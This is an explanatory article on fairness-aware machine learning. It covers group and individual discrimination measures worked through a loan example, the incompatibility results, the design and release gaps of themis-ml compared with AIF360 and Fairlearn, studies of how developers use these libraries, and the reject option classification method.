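# Fairness-aware machine learning toolkits and post-processing: themis-ml, reject option classification and discrimination-aware ensembles

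## Predictions, protected groups and measures of discrimination

Researchers in fairness-aware machine learning, a field of computer science, measure differences in how predictive models treat social groups and build methods to reduce them. Lenders, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, and a model that learns from past decisions can carry past discrimination into new ones. Programmers have packaged the measures and methods in software libraries, or toolkits. One of these is themis-ml, a Python library that Bantilan (2017) presented in *Themis-ml* and tested on bank credit data.

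Two of the methods in themis-ml, reject option classification and the discrimination-aware ensemble, leave a model as it is and change its predictions afterwards. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how one measures discrimination. There are many measures, and some conflict mathematically.

### A loan decision

Suppose a bank wants to use records of earlier borrowers to predict which loan applicants will repay. Each record contains *features*, such as income, employment and the purpose of the loan, and a *label*, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a *binary classifier*, a rule that assigns one of the two labels to each new applicant. Most classifiers compute a *score*, the estimated probability that the label is 1, and then compare it with a *threshold*. The bank approves applicants whose scores are above the threshold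 and refuses the others. Label 1 is called the *favourable label* because it leads to the outcome applicants want.

The usual threshold is 0.5. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that this minimises the number of errors and is the right choice when both kinds of error are equally harmful. A bank that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan should use a higher threshold for approving loans.

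A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which decisions should not discriminate. In the simplest case, it divides the applicants into an *advantaged group* and a *disadvantaged group*.

Deleting the protected attribute from the records may not prevent discrimination, because other features carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these "redundant encodings". *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. A browsing history contains hundreds of such features, and together they identify a person's sex fairly well. A classifier without the attribute can then reconstruct it and make practically the same decisions. Sometimes one feature is enough, as in redlining, which *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination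 in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes as the practice by which banks refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. Race was not a formal criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average.

### Measures about groups

The following table uses fictitious data for 300 applicants and a classifier that gives only two scores. It includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank does not know.

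| Group | Score | Applicants | Repay | Default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 | approve |
| Advantaged | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 80 | refuse |
| Disadvantaged | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 5 | approve |
| Disadvantaged | 0.2 | 75 | 15 | 60 | refuse |

Nearly every group measure compares one of five rates:

| Rate | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group that repays | 100/200 = 0.50 | 35/100 = 0.35 |
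| Approval rate | 100/200 = 0.50 | 25/100 = 0.25 |
| True positive rate: share of repayers approved | 80/100 = 0.80 | 20/35 = 0.57 |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters approved | 20/100 = 0.20 | 5/65 = 0.08 |
| Positive predictive value: share of approved who repay | 80/100 = 0.80 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The *mean difference* is the favourable-label rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group:

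mean difference = P(favourable | advantaged) − P(favourable | disadvantaged) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

A value of zero is *statistical parity*, often called demographic parity. The same formula applied to the recorded labels gives 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. The gap grows from 15 percentage points in the records to 25 in the decisions because the threshold turns graded scores into a yes or no.

How large is 0.25? That depends on how large the gap could have been. The *normalized mean difference* divides by the maximum possible at the given number of favourable labels:

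normalized mean difference = mean difference / d_max, where d_max = min( P(favourable) / P(advantaged), P(unfavourable) / P(disadvantaged) )

The bank approves 125 people. If they all belonged to the advantaged group, that group's approval rate would be 125/200 = 0.625 and the other group's would be zero, so d_max is 0.625 and the normalized value is 0.25/0.625 = 0.40. In the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, Bantilan found a mean difference of 0.20 between citizens and foreign workers but a normalized difference of 0.64, because the largest possible gap in the data was only about 0.31. For men and women the two figures were almost the same (0.075 and 0.077). Žliobaitė compared the measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination and recommends the normalized version whenever groups or labels are unbalanced. For example, if 90% of people belong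 to the disadvantaged group and 90% of all labels are favourable, the worst possible discrimination produces a mean difference of only 0.11.

The *disparate impact ratio* divides where the mean difference subtracts:

disparate impact ratio = P(favourable | disadvantaged) / P(favourable | advantaged) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5

A ratio of 1 means parity. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio, which comes from the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulation. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Python toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the rule is not valid outside that setting. Žliobaitė advises against ratios altogether because they are hard to interpret when favourable labels are rare. Approval rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5, though they differ by only one percentage point.

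The sign of the difference depends on the toolkit, so anyone comparing results across toolkits should check it. In themis-ml's *Source code for themis_ml.metrics*, the mean difference is advantaged minus disadvantaged, so the bank's result is +0.25. AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) subtracts in the other direction and returns −0.25. AIF360's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* also lists `mean_difference` as an alias for this quantity, so the same name has opposite signs in the two libraries. Fairlearn subtracts the smallest rate from the largest, so its result is 0.25 whichever group has the lower rate.

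All of these measures count every difference between the groups as possible discrimination, which can be misleading. For example, in 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to graduate study. Yet according to Fairlearn's guide, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Žliobaitė therefore recommends sorting people into strata with similar qualifications and measuring within each stratum. Someone must then decide which qualifications are legitimate grounds for a difference, because no formula can determine this.

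Hardt and colleagues instead compare people with the same actual outcome. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The bank does not meet this requirement, because its true positive rates differ by 0.80 − 0.57 = 0.23. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates, but the bank's differ by 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

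| Criterion | Formula, for decision ŷ and recorded label y |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | P(ŷ=1 \| y=1, advantaged) = P(ŷ=1 \| y=1, disadvantaged) |
| Equalized odds | the same equation, and also P(ŷ=1 \| y=0, advantaged) = P(ŷ=1 \| y=0, disadvantaged) |

They object to statistical parity for two reasons. A bank could achieve it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval percentages matched. Parity would also rule out a perfect classifier when the groups repay at different rates. In the table, a bank that approved exactly the people who repay would have approval rates of 0.50 and 0.35, a mean difference of 0.15. It would still satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups.

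This second argument holds only if the recorded labels are reliable. Repayment is a fairly objective fact, but "hired" or "rated suitable" is somebody's judgement, and a classifier that perfectly reproduces a biased judgement will satisfy equalized odds. Statistical parity doesn't require a true outcome, which is one reason it is popular, but tampering with labels can make it misleading too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. Traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but a measurement using audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

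*Calibration within groups* concerns the score itself. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines it as requiring that, among the members of each group who receive score v, a share v truly have the label that the score predicts.

P(y=1 | score = v, group) = v, for every score v and both groups

The bank's classifier is calibrated. Of the people with a score of 0.8, 80 in 100 repay in the advantaged group and 20 in 25 in the other. Of those with a score of 0.2, 20 in 100 and 15 in 75 repay. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.8 therefore has no reason to ask which group the applicant belongs to. Without calibration the officer would have a reason, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues regard the condition as crucial. But the groups still differ in the share of creditworthy applicants the classifier refuses, which is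 20% in the advantaged group and 43% in the other.

### Measures about individuals

Group rates show little about how the bank treats any particular applicant. Individual measures are based on the idea that similar people should receive similar labels. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 software projects that use fairness libraries and found that developers concentrate on group measures and use individual ones less.

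*Consistency* compares each person's label with the labels of the k people whose features are most similar, the nearest neighbours. In Žliobaitė's survey the formula for N people is

consistency = 1 − (1 / kN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|, where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i

If the bank refuses an applicant and approves four of that applicant's five nearest neighbours, the disagreement for this person is 4/5. Consistency is 1 minus the average disagreement over all applicants. The direction of this score is also easy to misread. With this formula, which AIF360 broadly follows, 1 is the best value, whereas Bantilan describes a consistency score in which 0 means no discrimination and 1 means maximum discrimination.

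Žliobaitė shows that consistency can miss even extreme discrimination. Suppose the only feature is the neighbourhood, all white applicants live in one neighbourhood and all non-white applicants in another, and the bank approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and refuses everyone in the second. Each applicant gets the same decision as their nearest neighbours, so consistency is perfect, even though the mean difference is 1, the worst possible value.

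The *situation test score* avoids this particular failure by looking for neighbours in both groups. For each member of the disadvantaged group, one takes the k most similar people in the advantaged group and the k most similar in the disadvantaged group, and computes

diff(i) = favourable share among the advantaged neighbours − favourable share among the disadvantaged neighbours

The score is the fraction of the disadvantaged group for whom diff(i) is at least a chosen threshold t. Suppose eight of the ten male applicants most similar to a woman were approved, compared with three of the ten most similar female applicants. Her difference is 0.5, so with t = 0.3 she counts as a victim of discrimination. In the version Bantilan describes, the score ranges from 0, for no discrimination, to 1. Both measures depend on how someone chooses to define similarity, and a definition that uses a feature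 such as neighbourhood can bring in the protected attribute indirectly.

Individual and group measures can also conflict. To reach statistical parity without refusing anyone it now approves, the bank would have to approve 25 disadvantaged applicants with a score of 0.2 while refusing every advantaged applicant with that score. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes the general effect, in which thresholds that differ by group can equalise acceptance rates but lead to different decisions for similar people.

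### Why the group measures conflict

The conflict among group measures became public through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

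Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from the definitions alone. It reproduces the false positive rates in the table, 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for the advantaged group and 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 0.08 for the disadvantaged group. If the bank keeps PPV at 0.80 in both groups and raises the disadvantaged group's true positive rate to 0.80 as well, that group's false positive rate becomes 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.11, against 0.20 for the advantaged group. When PPV is equal and base rates differ, at least one of the error rates has to differ. Base rates do differ in the COMPAS data, where 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *Data Governance for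 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes the error rates for a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap between the groups does not close at any threshold.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. In place of error rates they use average scores: repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and so should defaulters. Let y be the average for repayers and x the average for defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of repayers in each group. For the table this means

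advantaged: 100x + 100y = 100

disadvantaged: 65x + 35y = 35

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 30x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with every defaulter scoring 0 and every repayer scoring 1. Otherwise, the conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal, because the two equations then describe the same line. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

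Statistical parity fares no better. Under calibration a group's average score equals its base rate, here 0.50 and 0.35, so the averages cannot match. As for equalized odds, a group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

(0.50 − 0.35) × (TPR − FPR)

which is zero only when TPR equals FPR, that is, when repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this conclusion and give a hypothetical mortgage lender as an example. Among 6,000 experienced workers a third repay, and among 2,000 young workers a tenth do. The lender selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. Both criteria hold, and the lender might as well have drawn lots.

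The theorems allow a bank to combine a calibrated score with decisions that satisfy equalized odds. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) traces the mistaken belief that they rule this out to applying calibration to scores and the error-rate condition to yes-or-no decisions. In the table, the bank could leave the scores unchanged, approve at random about 76% of the advantaged applicants with score 0.8, and approve all disadvantaged applicants with that score plus about 8% of those with score 0.2. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 0.61 and a false positive rate of 0.15. The conflict would reappear in repayment rates, since 80% of approved applicants in the advantaged group would repay, compared with 68% in the disadvantaged group.

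Which criterion should be relaxed depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention decisions, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads with a single threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that reporting only one measure hides the losses on the others.

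### Where a developer can intervene

Methods for reducing these disparities fall into three families by the stage at which they act. *Pre-processing* methods change the training data, for example by altering some labels or giving some records more weight. *In-training* methods, often called in-processing, change the learning procedure, for example by adding a penalty for discrimination to the quantity the algorithm minimises. *Post-processing* methods change only the finished model's predictions.

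## What fairness-aware toolkits provide

The main benefit of a toolkit is that its measures and methods share a common form, so a developer can try relabelling the training data first and adjusting the predictions next without rewriting the rest of the program. Saving code matters less, since a programmer could write the mean difference in two lines and several of the methods for reducing it are also short. Bantilan built themis-ml on scikit-learn, a general machine learning library for Python, so that it would fit into work that data scientists, academic teams and companies were already doing.

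### The four roles in themis-ml

Bantilan divides a scikit-learn classification program into four roles. A *transformer* prepares the raw data, for example by putting all features on the same scale. An *estimator* learns a model from the data, a *scorer* evaluates the model, and a *predictor* produces labels for new cases. Tools in the same role share commands: `fit` learns from data, `transform` returns changed data, and `predict` returns labels. A programmer can therefore usually replace one type of model with another by changing a single line.

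These commands normally take two inputs, a table of features X with one row per person and a list of labels y. Themis-ml adds a third input, s, which is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for members of the advantaged group. If this information were in X, a classifier would learn from it like any other feature. Keeping it separate lets a bank train a model without the applicants' sex and still measure how differently the model treats men and women.

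Each role has its own fairness methods. The transformers are pre-processing methods, which relabel, reweight or resample the training data. Of the two estimators, the *prejudice remover* penalises a model during training if its predictions depend on s. The *additive counterfactually fair model* first predicts every feature from s, then trains the classifier only on what is left over, such as the part of a person's income that group membership does not predict. The predictors are reject option classification and the discrimination-aware ensemble, and the scorers are the mean difference, the normalized mean difference, consistency and the situation test score.

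The methods differ in when they need s, the applicant's group. Relabelling uses it only to prepare the training data, so the classifier can then work without it. Reject option classification and the additive counterfactually fair model need it for every new applicant. The latter uses it to compute the part of each applicant's features that s does not predict, both in training and for new applicants.

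### From measuring to relabelling

The following program measures discrimination in the records, relabels them, trains a classifier and measures discrimination again. It follows the notation of Bantilan's paper and omits the lines that load the data and libraries.

```python
# 1. Measure the recorded labels
mean_difference(y_train, s_train)

# 2. Relabel the training data
relabeller = Relabeller(ranker=LogisticRegression())
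new_y = relabeller.fit_transform(X_train, y_train, s_train)

# 3. Train an ordinary classifier on the new labels
model = LogisticRegression()
model.fit(X_train, new_y)

# 4. Predict for new people and measure again
pred = model.predict(X_test)
mean_difference(pred, s_test)
```

In step 1, the released version returns the result with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. Bantilan (2018) runs this step on the German Credit data in a conference tutorial, *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*. The 95% interval for men and women is 0.013 to 0.136. For citizens and foreign workers it is much wider, from 0.049 to 0.349, because only 37 of the 1,000 applicants are coded as citizens. Reporting only the estimate of 0.20 would make the second result look more certain than it is.

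Step 2 trains a preliminary model, the *ranker*, to rank people by how likely they are to have the favourable label. It then gives that label to some high-ranked members of the disadvantaged group and removes it from some low-ranked members of the advantaged group, until both groups have the same share of favourable labels. It does not change X. Step 3 is ordinary scikit-learn code and could use any other type of classifier.

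Step 4 is necessary because equal shares in the training labels do not guarantee equal shares in the predictions. Other features can still act as proxies for the group, and the threshold can widen a gap, as in the bank example. To measure the model's accuracy, the bank should compare `pred` with the original test labels, because the relabelled data no longer record who repaid.

To try reject option classification instead, the developer drops step 2 and wraps the classifier in another object:

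```python
model = SingleROClassifier(estimator=LogisticRegression())
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
pred = model.predict(X_test, s_test)
mean_difference(pred, s_test)
```

The important change is in the third line, where `predict` now takes s. This is inconvenient in practice because many ready-made scikit-learn tools call `predict` with X alone. In the tutorial, Bantilan wrote a loop by hand to repeat the comparison on 100 different splits of the data into training and test sets.

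### Three principles and a narrow scope

Bantilan takes over scikit-learn's general design principles, such as consistency and sensible defaults, and adds three for fairness.

*Model flexibility* means preferring methods that work with many types of model, because users may have little or no control over how a model is trained. Of the methods in themis-ml, relabelling works with any classifier, but reweighting needs one that accepts a weight for each person. Reject option classification needs a classifier that produces scores, whereas the ensemble method can use classifiers that return only labels. The prejudice remover is the least flexible, since the paper offers it only as a version of logistic regression.

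*Fairness as performance* means that developers should be able to optimise a model for fairness as well as accuracy. This is difficult when the two conflict. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 75% and a mean difference of 0.10, and another has 73% and 0.04. A program that searches automatically for the best settings needs a single number to rank them, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in mean difference. Bantilan leaves how to combine the two measures to future work.

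The third principle is *transparency of the fairness-utility trade-off*. Fairer models often predict less accurately, and a company deciding whether to use one should see how much accuracy it would lose. The examples in the paper and the tutorial therefore report a measure of predictive power next to the mean difference.

All of this applies only to one binary protected attribute and one binary label. Age, for example, has to be split into "below 25" and "above 25". This does not cover models that predict an interest rate or sort applicants into five risk classes.

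The library also doesn't handle two protected attributes at once. In the tutorial, Bantilan runs reject option classification once for sex and once for foreign-worker status, which produces two sets of predictions for the same people. If a woman is a citizen and her score is very close to 0.5, the first run approves her because she is a woman, and the second refuses her because she is a citizen. The library provides no way to choose which prediction the bank should use.

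Bantilan lists the combined effect of multiple methods as an open question. For example, a bank could relabel its training data and then apply reject option classification to the resulting model. The paper also notes that relabelling treats fairness as an equal distribution of benefits. Distributing them according to need would require further assumptions about what each group needs.

### What the releases contain

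The paper presents all these methods as parts of themis-ml, but anyone who installs the library will find fewer. The notes for themis-ml's *initial release* list six of the eleven measures and methods:

| Measure or method | Role | Code example in the paper | Listed in the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | transformer | yes | yes |
| Reweighting | transformer | yes | yes |
| Sampling | transformer | yes | no |
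| Prejudice remover | estimator | yes | no |
| Additive counterfactually fair model | estimator | yes | yes |
| Reject option classification | predictor | yes | yes |
| Discrimination-aware ensemble | predictor | no | no |
| Mean difference | scorer | yes | yes |
| Normalized mean difference | scorer | yes | yes |
| Consistency | scorer | yes | no |
| Situation test score | scorer | yes | no |

themis-ml's *Releases*, the full list of release notes, adds nothing to these methods, and the entry for the last version, 0.0.4, mentions only a tutorial. *AI Fairness 360*, the 2018 paper that introduced AIF360, confirms the gap: according to *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the themis-ml repository contains only a subset of the methods in Bantilan's paper.

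The OECD's catalogue of AI tools, by contrast, lists the ensemble method, the prejudice remover, sampling and both individual measures among the techniques implemented in themis-ml. The OECD says it does not vet the entries. The release notes are better evidence because they describe specific versions of the code. A GitHub issue, which developers usually use to record a bug or planned work, also describes the prejudice remover and refers to the original research for implementation details.

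themis-ml's *Python Module Index* (2017) has no entry for `linear_model`, although the tutorial imports the additive counterfactually fair model from that module. A missing index entry therefore does not prove that the code is missing.

Readers cannot simply copy the paper's code, even for the methods that do exist. The code imports relabelling from a module named `preprocess`, but the released module is `preprocessing`. It passes s to reject option classification during both training and prediction, while the tutorial passes it only during prediction. The consistency example could not work as printed because it makes the same call, with y and s, for the recorded labels and for the predictions, so the difference between the two results is always zero. It also leaves out X, which is needed to find anyone's nearest neighbours.

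Bantilan published the first two versions of themis-ml on 22 September 2017 and the last two on 7 January 2018. According to the front page of its documentation, *A fairness-aware machine learning library*, it supports only Python 2.7 and 3.6, which the Python developers no longer maintain. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the code to October 2020 and lists 14 unresolved issues. Bantilan archived the repository on 31 May 2023, so people can still read and copy the code but can no longer contribute to it. Themis-ml is now more useful as a compact example of how to design a fairness-aware library than as software for a bank to use.

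Themis-ml is also easy to confuse with Themis, a tool from a research group at the University of Massachusetts. Ecosyste.ms describes Themis as "a software fairness tester" and dates its repository to August 2016, a year before themis-ml. Themis automatically generates test cases for a finished system and measures discrimination in its decisions, but does not retrain the system or correct its output. The similar names are probably a coincidence, since Bantilan explains that themis-ml is named after the Greek titaness of justice.

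### AIF360 and Fairlearn

IBM published AIF360, a much larger toolkit than themis-ml, in 2018, the year of themis-ml's last release. *AI Fairness 360* reports 71 measures and nine mitigation algorithms at launch, covering all three families of methods. By 2025 the toolkit had at least 13 algorithms, according to the table in which Das and colleagues match methods to libraries.

The main design difference between themis-ml and AIF360 is how they represent data. In themis-ml, X, y and s are separate lists, and the programmer has to keep them in the same order. AIF360 puts features, labels and protected attributes into one *dataset object*, which also records which label is favourable and which group is privileged. Every AIF360 algorithm takes and returns a dataset. Pre-processing methods return one with changed features, labels or weights, while classifiers and post-processing methods return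 one with predicted labels. Because predictions and records have the same form, the developer can apply the same measure before training, after training and after correction.

After each change to a dataset, AIF360 creates a new dataset that links to the previous one and records the algorithm that produced it. A bank could later check which version of its records it used to train a model. AIF360 also includes *explainers*, which describe the results of the measures in words for people who do not know the formulas.

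The drawback of this design is that developers must first convert their data into AIF360's format. This may be inconvenient for developers with existing scikit-learn programs, and AIF360 now has a second interface in scikit-learn's style. Post-processing is still awkward in that interface because a scikit-learn *pipeline*, which chains several steps into one object, expects only one step to be a model, while reject option classification needs predictions from an already trained model. AIF360 provides a wrapper to get around this.

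Fairlearn also follows scikit-learn, but asks the developer a different question. In themis-ml one chooses a technique and then measures how much the discrimination has fallen. In Fairlearn one chooses a *constraint*, such as demographic parity, and an objective, such as accuracy, and the algorithm looks for the best result on the objective that satisfies the constraint. For example, this code applies Fairlearn's threshold optimizer, which looks for a suitable cut-off for each group:

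```python
model = ThresholdOptimizer(
    estimator=LogisticRegression(),
    constraints="demographic_parity",
    objective="accuracy_score")
model.fit(X_train, y_train, sensitive_features=s_train)
pred = model.predict(X_test, sensitive_features=s_test)
```

The argument `sensitive_features` serves the same purpose as s in themis-ml. The constraint is now visible in the code, so a colleague reading the program can see which definition of fairness the developer chose and object to it. In the themis-ml program above, the goal of equal shares is hidden inside the relabeller. But the distinction between the toolkits is not absolute, because AIF360 also lets the developer name a measure and a target range for its value when using reject option classification.

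Fairlearn has far fewer mitigation methods than AIF360 (four in the table by Das and colleagues), but a community of developers has maintained it for much longer than themis-ml was maintained. An Ecosyste.ms record from about April 2026 lists 16 releases and 135 open issues, and the code had last changed about seven months earlier.

### Documentation and BiMi Sheets

More choice makes it harder to know which method suits a given problem. Developers need to know whether a method works with their existing model, how many groups it can handle and which definition of fairness it targets. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, looked for this information in the online documentation of 20 methods, including 13 from AIF360 and four from Fairlearn.

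Defrance and colleagues often found information about the methods missing or scattered. For 11 of the 13 AIF360 methods, including reject option classification, the documentation did not make clear what kinds of protected attribute the method could handle, such as one attribute with two values or several attributes at once. They also found no statement of whether reject option classification guarantees that the fairness criterion will hold, and only a reader with advanced knowledge could work out which models it is compatible with. The test was lenient because it recorded only whether the information existed, not how easily a reader could find it.

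Missing details matter because a method that works well in one setting may be wrong for another, a problem known as the "portability trap". A developer might take a method designed for yes-or-no decisions and use it on risk scores, where it performs worse than a method designed for scores. Defrance and colleagues therefore propose BiMi Sheets (from "bias mitigation"), standard information sheets with six sections. Each combines fixed labels, which make methods searchable and comparable, with free text for the details. The table shows how one might fill in a sheet for reject option classification in themis-ml:

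| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | themis-ml 0.0.4, by Niels Bantilan, MIT licence |
| Method description | changes uncertain predictions according to group; binary classification |
| Pipeline architecture | post-processing; needs a model that produces scores |
| Fairness type | group fairness; one protected attribute with two values; strength adjustable, no guarantee |
| Implementation constraints | Python 2.7 or 3.6; works with scikit-learn |
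| Tested use cases | German Credit |

A developer with a current version of Python, or with two protected attributes, could rule the method out in half a minute.

Some methods guarantee a fairness criterion and fail if they cannot meet it, while others have a setting that makes the intervention stronger or weaker. Defrance and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners sometimes preferred an improvement without a guarantee, because a guarantee can reduce other kinds of performance too much.

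The website launched with 24 sheets and accepts new ones after review. Their value depends on whether developers of toolkits and methods write them. Even a complete sheet does not show whether changing predictions is the right response to a bank's problem, and Defrance and colleagues state that they have not solved the portability trap.

### How developers use the toolkits

Most public code that uses fairness libraries is written for learning. On 20 March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for code using any of 13 Python fairness libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn and themis-ml, and found 1,885 repositories. After they removed those that only mentioned a library or imported it without using it, 204 remained. About 71% of these were tutorials, experiments and similar exercises. The other 60 dealt with practical problems such as credit approval, hospital stays and police stops.

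Even among the 204, a call to a fairness library is not always related to fairness. Das and colleagues mention a project that used only a function for converting data, which had no effect on fairness. Their study also covers only public code, and banks and insurers rarely publish theirs, so it cannot show how many of them use fairness methods in actual decisions.

Das and colleagues looked at how developers measured bias in the 60 practical projects. They classify 83% of the projects as using "utility" metrics, such as counts of false positives, and 17% as using ready-made group measures directly. None used individual measures. More than 17% of the projects may have compared groups, because a developer can count false positives separately for each group without calling a function named "equalized odds".

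Which methods do developers use to reduce the bias they find? The summary by Das and colleagues names in-training methods as the most common. In their discussion of trends, however, they write that pre-processing has "always been the most dominant" approach, and in the next sentence that in-training methods have become the most popular over time. These statements cannot all be true, but the figures support the summary:

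| Family | Share of mitigation use | Count in the breakdown by use case |
|---|---|---|
| In-training | 44.8% | 25 |
| Pre-processing | 37.9% | 16 |
| Post-processing | 17.2% | 8 |

The counts in the last column are higher than the number of projects because a project that uses several methods is counted more than once. The trend passage most likely means that pre-processing led in the early years and in-training methods later overtook it. The three shares exactly match 13, 11 and 5 out of 29, numbers small enough that a few more projects could change the order.

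Post-processing was the least common family, and all of it fell into a category that Das and colleagues call "probabilistic label change", which uses a model's scores to decide which labels to alter. Even so, this was the most common single technique of any kind until 2021. One credit-scoring project applied both reject option classification and an equalized-odds method from AIF360 to five different types of model. Nobody in the sample used the simpler approach of changing labels at random until the groups match.

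A fairness toolkit cannot stop developers from misreading the metrics it computes. Das and colleagues print part of a program that examines the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police for differences by ethnicity. AIF360 computes the disparate impact ratio correctly, but the developer then records its distance from 0.5, even though parity is a ratio of 1. A model that gave one group the favourable label half as often as the other would therefore get a distance of zero and appear perfectly fair, while a model with equal rates would appear less fair.

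Developers and users also discuss their difficulties on the libraries' GitHub pages, from which Das and colleagues collected 4,212 texts (989 issues and 3,223 comments). They used an algorithm to group the texts by shared words, then read samples to name the groups. Datasets were the largest topic, with 33% of the texts, followed by requests for opinions (20%) and questions about choosing and preparing features (12%). Many users also had trouble installing the software.

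These figures are weak evidence for Das and colleagues' conclusion that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a given context, though the conclusion may well be true. Das and colleagues group datasets, opinions and the meaning of fairness into one category, which accounts for 55% of the texts. Datasets and opinions make up 53 of those points, so only about 2% of the texts were mainly about the meaning of fairness. Some of the requests for opinions were about general software questions, such as whether to rely on another package. People who do not realise they have chosen the wrong measure are also unlikely to ask about it, as the police example suggests.

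A toolkit's maintainers may also abandon it after a developer has chosen it. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) catalogs 62 open-source fairness projects. Only 32%, or about 20, were active as of 2024, meaning that someone had changed the code within the past year. Of all 62, 30 could only detect bias and 32 could also reduce it.

About half of the active projects offered in-training methods, while pre-processing and post-processing were more common among the inactive ones. This matches the shift that Das and colleagues found in the use of the libraries, but it does not show that post-processing works less well. Reject option classification takes only a few lines of code and needs little upkeep, so its developers may have had no reason to change it. Mim and colleagues did not test the methods and took much of their information from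 the projects' documentation.

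## Reject option classification

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012) introduced reject option classification in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*. The method keeps a classifier's confident predictions and assigns the uncertain ones by group membership. To use it, a bank needs each applicant's score and group, and a threshold, θ, that determines which predictions count as uncertain. The bank does not need the training data or access to the model's internals, so it can also use the method with a model bought from someone else.

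### The rule

Let p be an applicant's score, and let θ be between 0.5 and 1. The rule has three steps:

1. Compute max(p, 1 − p), the classifier's confidence in the more likely label. Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 both give 0.55.
2. If the confidence is θ or higher, keep the usual label. The bank approves the applicant if p is above 0.5 and refuses otherwise.
3. If the confidence is below θ, the applicant is in the *critical region*. There the bank approves every member of the disadvantaged group and refuses every member of the advantaged group.

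With θ = 0.6, the critical region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, excludes from this region applicants whose confidence is exactly θ, while *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) includes them. The difference matters only when many applicants share the same score.

Reject option classification also requires deciding which group is disadvantaged. The textbook chapter *Post-processing Algorithms* uses the group with the lower base rate, whereas in AIF360 the developer specifies the groups. These approaches can disagree, because a group with a history of unfair treatment may have the higher base rate in a particular data set. The textbook's version would then work against that group.

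Reject option classification takes its name from an older technique in which a classifier leaves some cases undecided. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) traces this technique to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and a loss of δ to every undecided case. If p is the probability of the positive label, the more likely label is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so leaving a case undecided gives a lower expected loss when this probability is greater than δ. With δ = 0.4, the classifier leaves all scores between 0.4 and 0.6 undecided, and a loan officer can review those applications.

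Reject option classification picks out the same people as the older technique, but it labels them automatically instead of sending them to a loan officer. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang assumed that bias has most influence on close decisions, so they used these cases to correct for it. The name causes confusion. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Reject Option Classification*, warns that the method "may reject too many instances". That is a problem for the older technique, because somebody has to decide each rejected case. The 2012 method labels every case, and a wider critical region means that group membership decides more of them.

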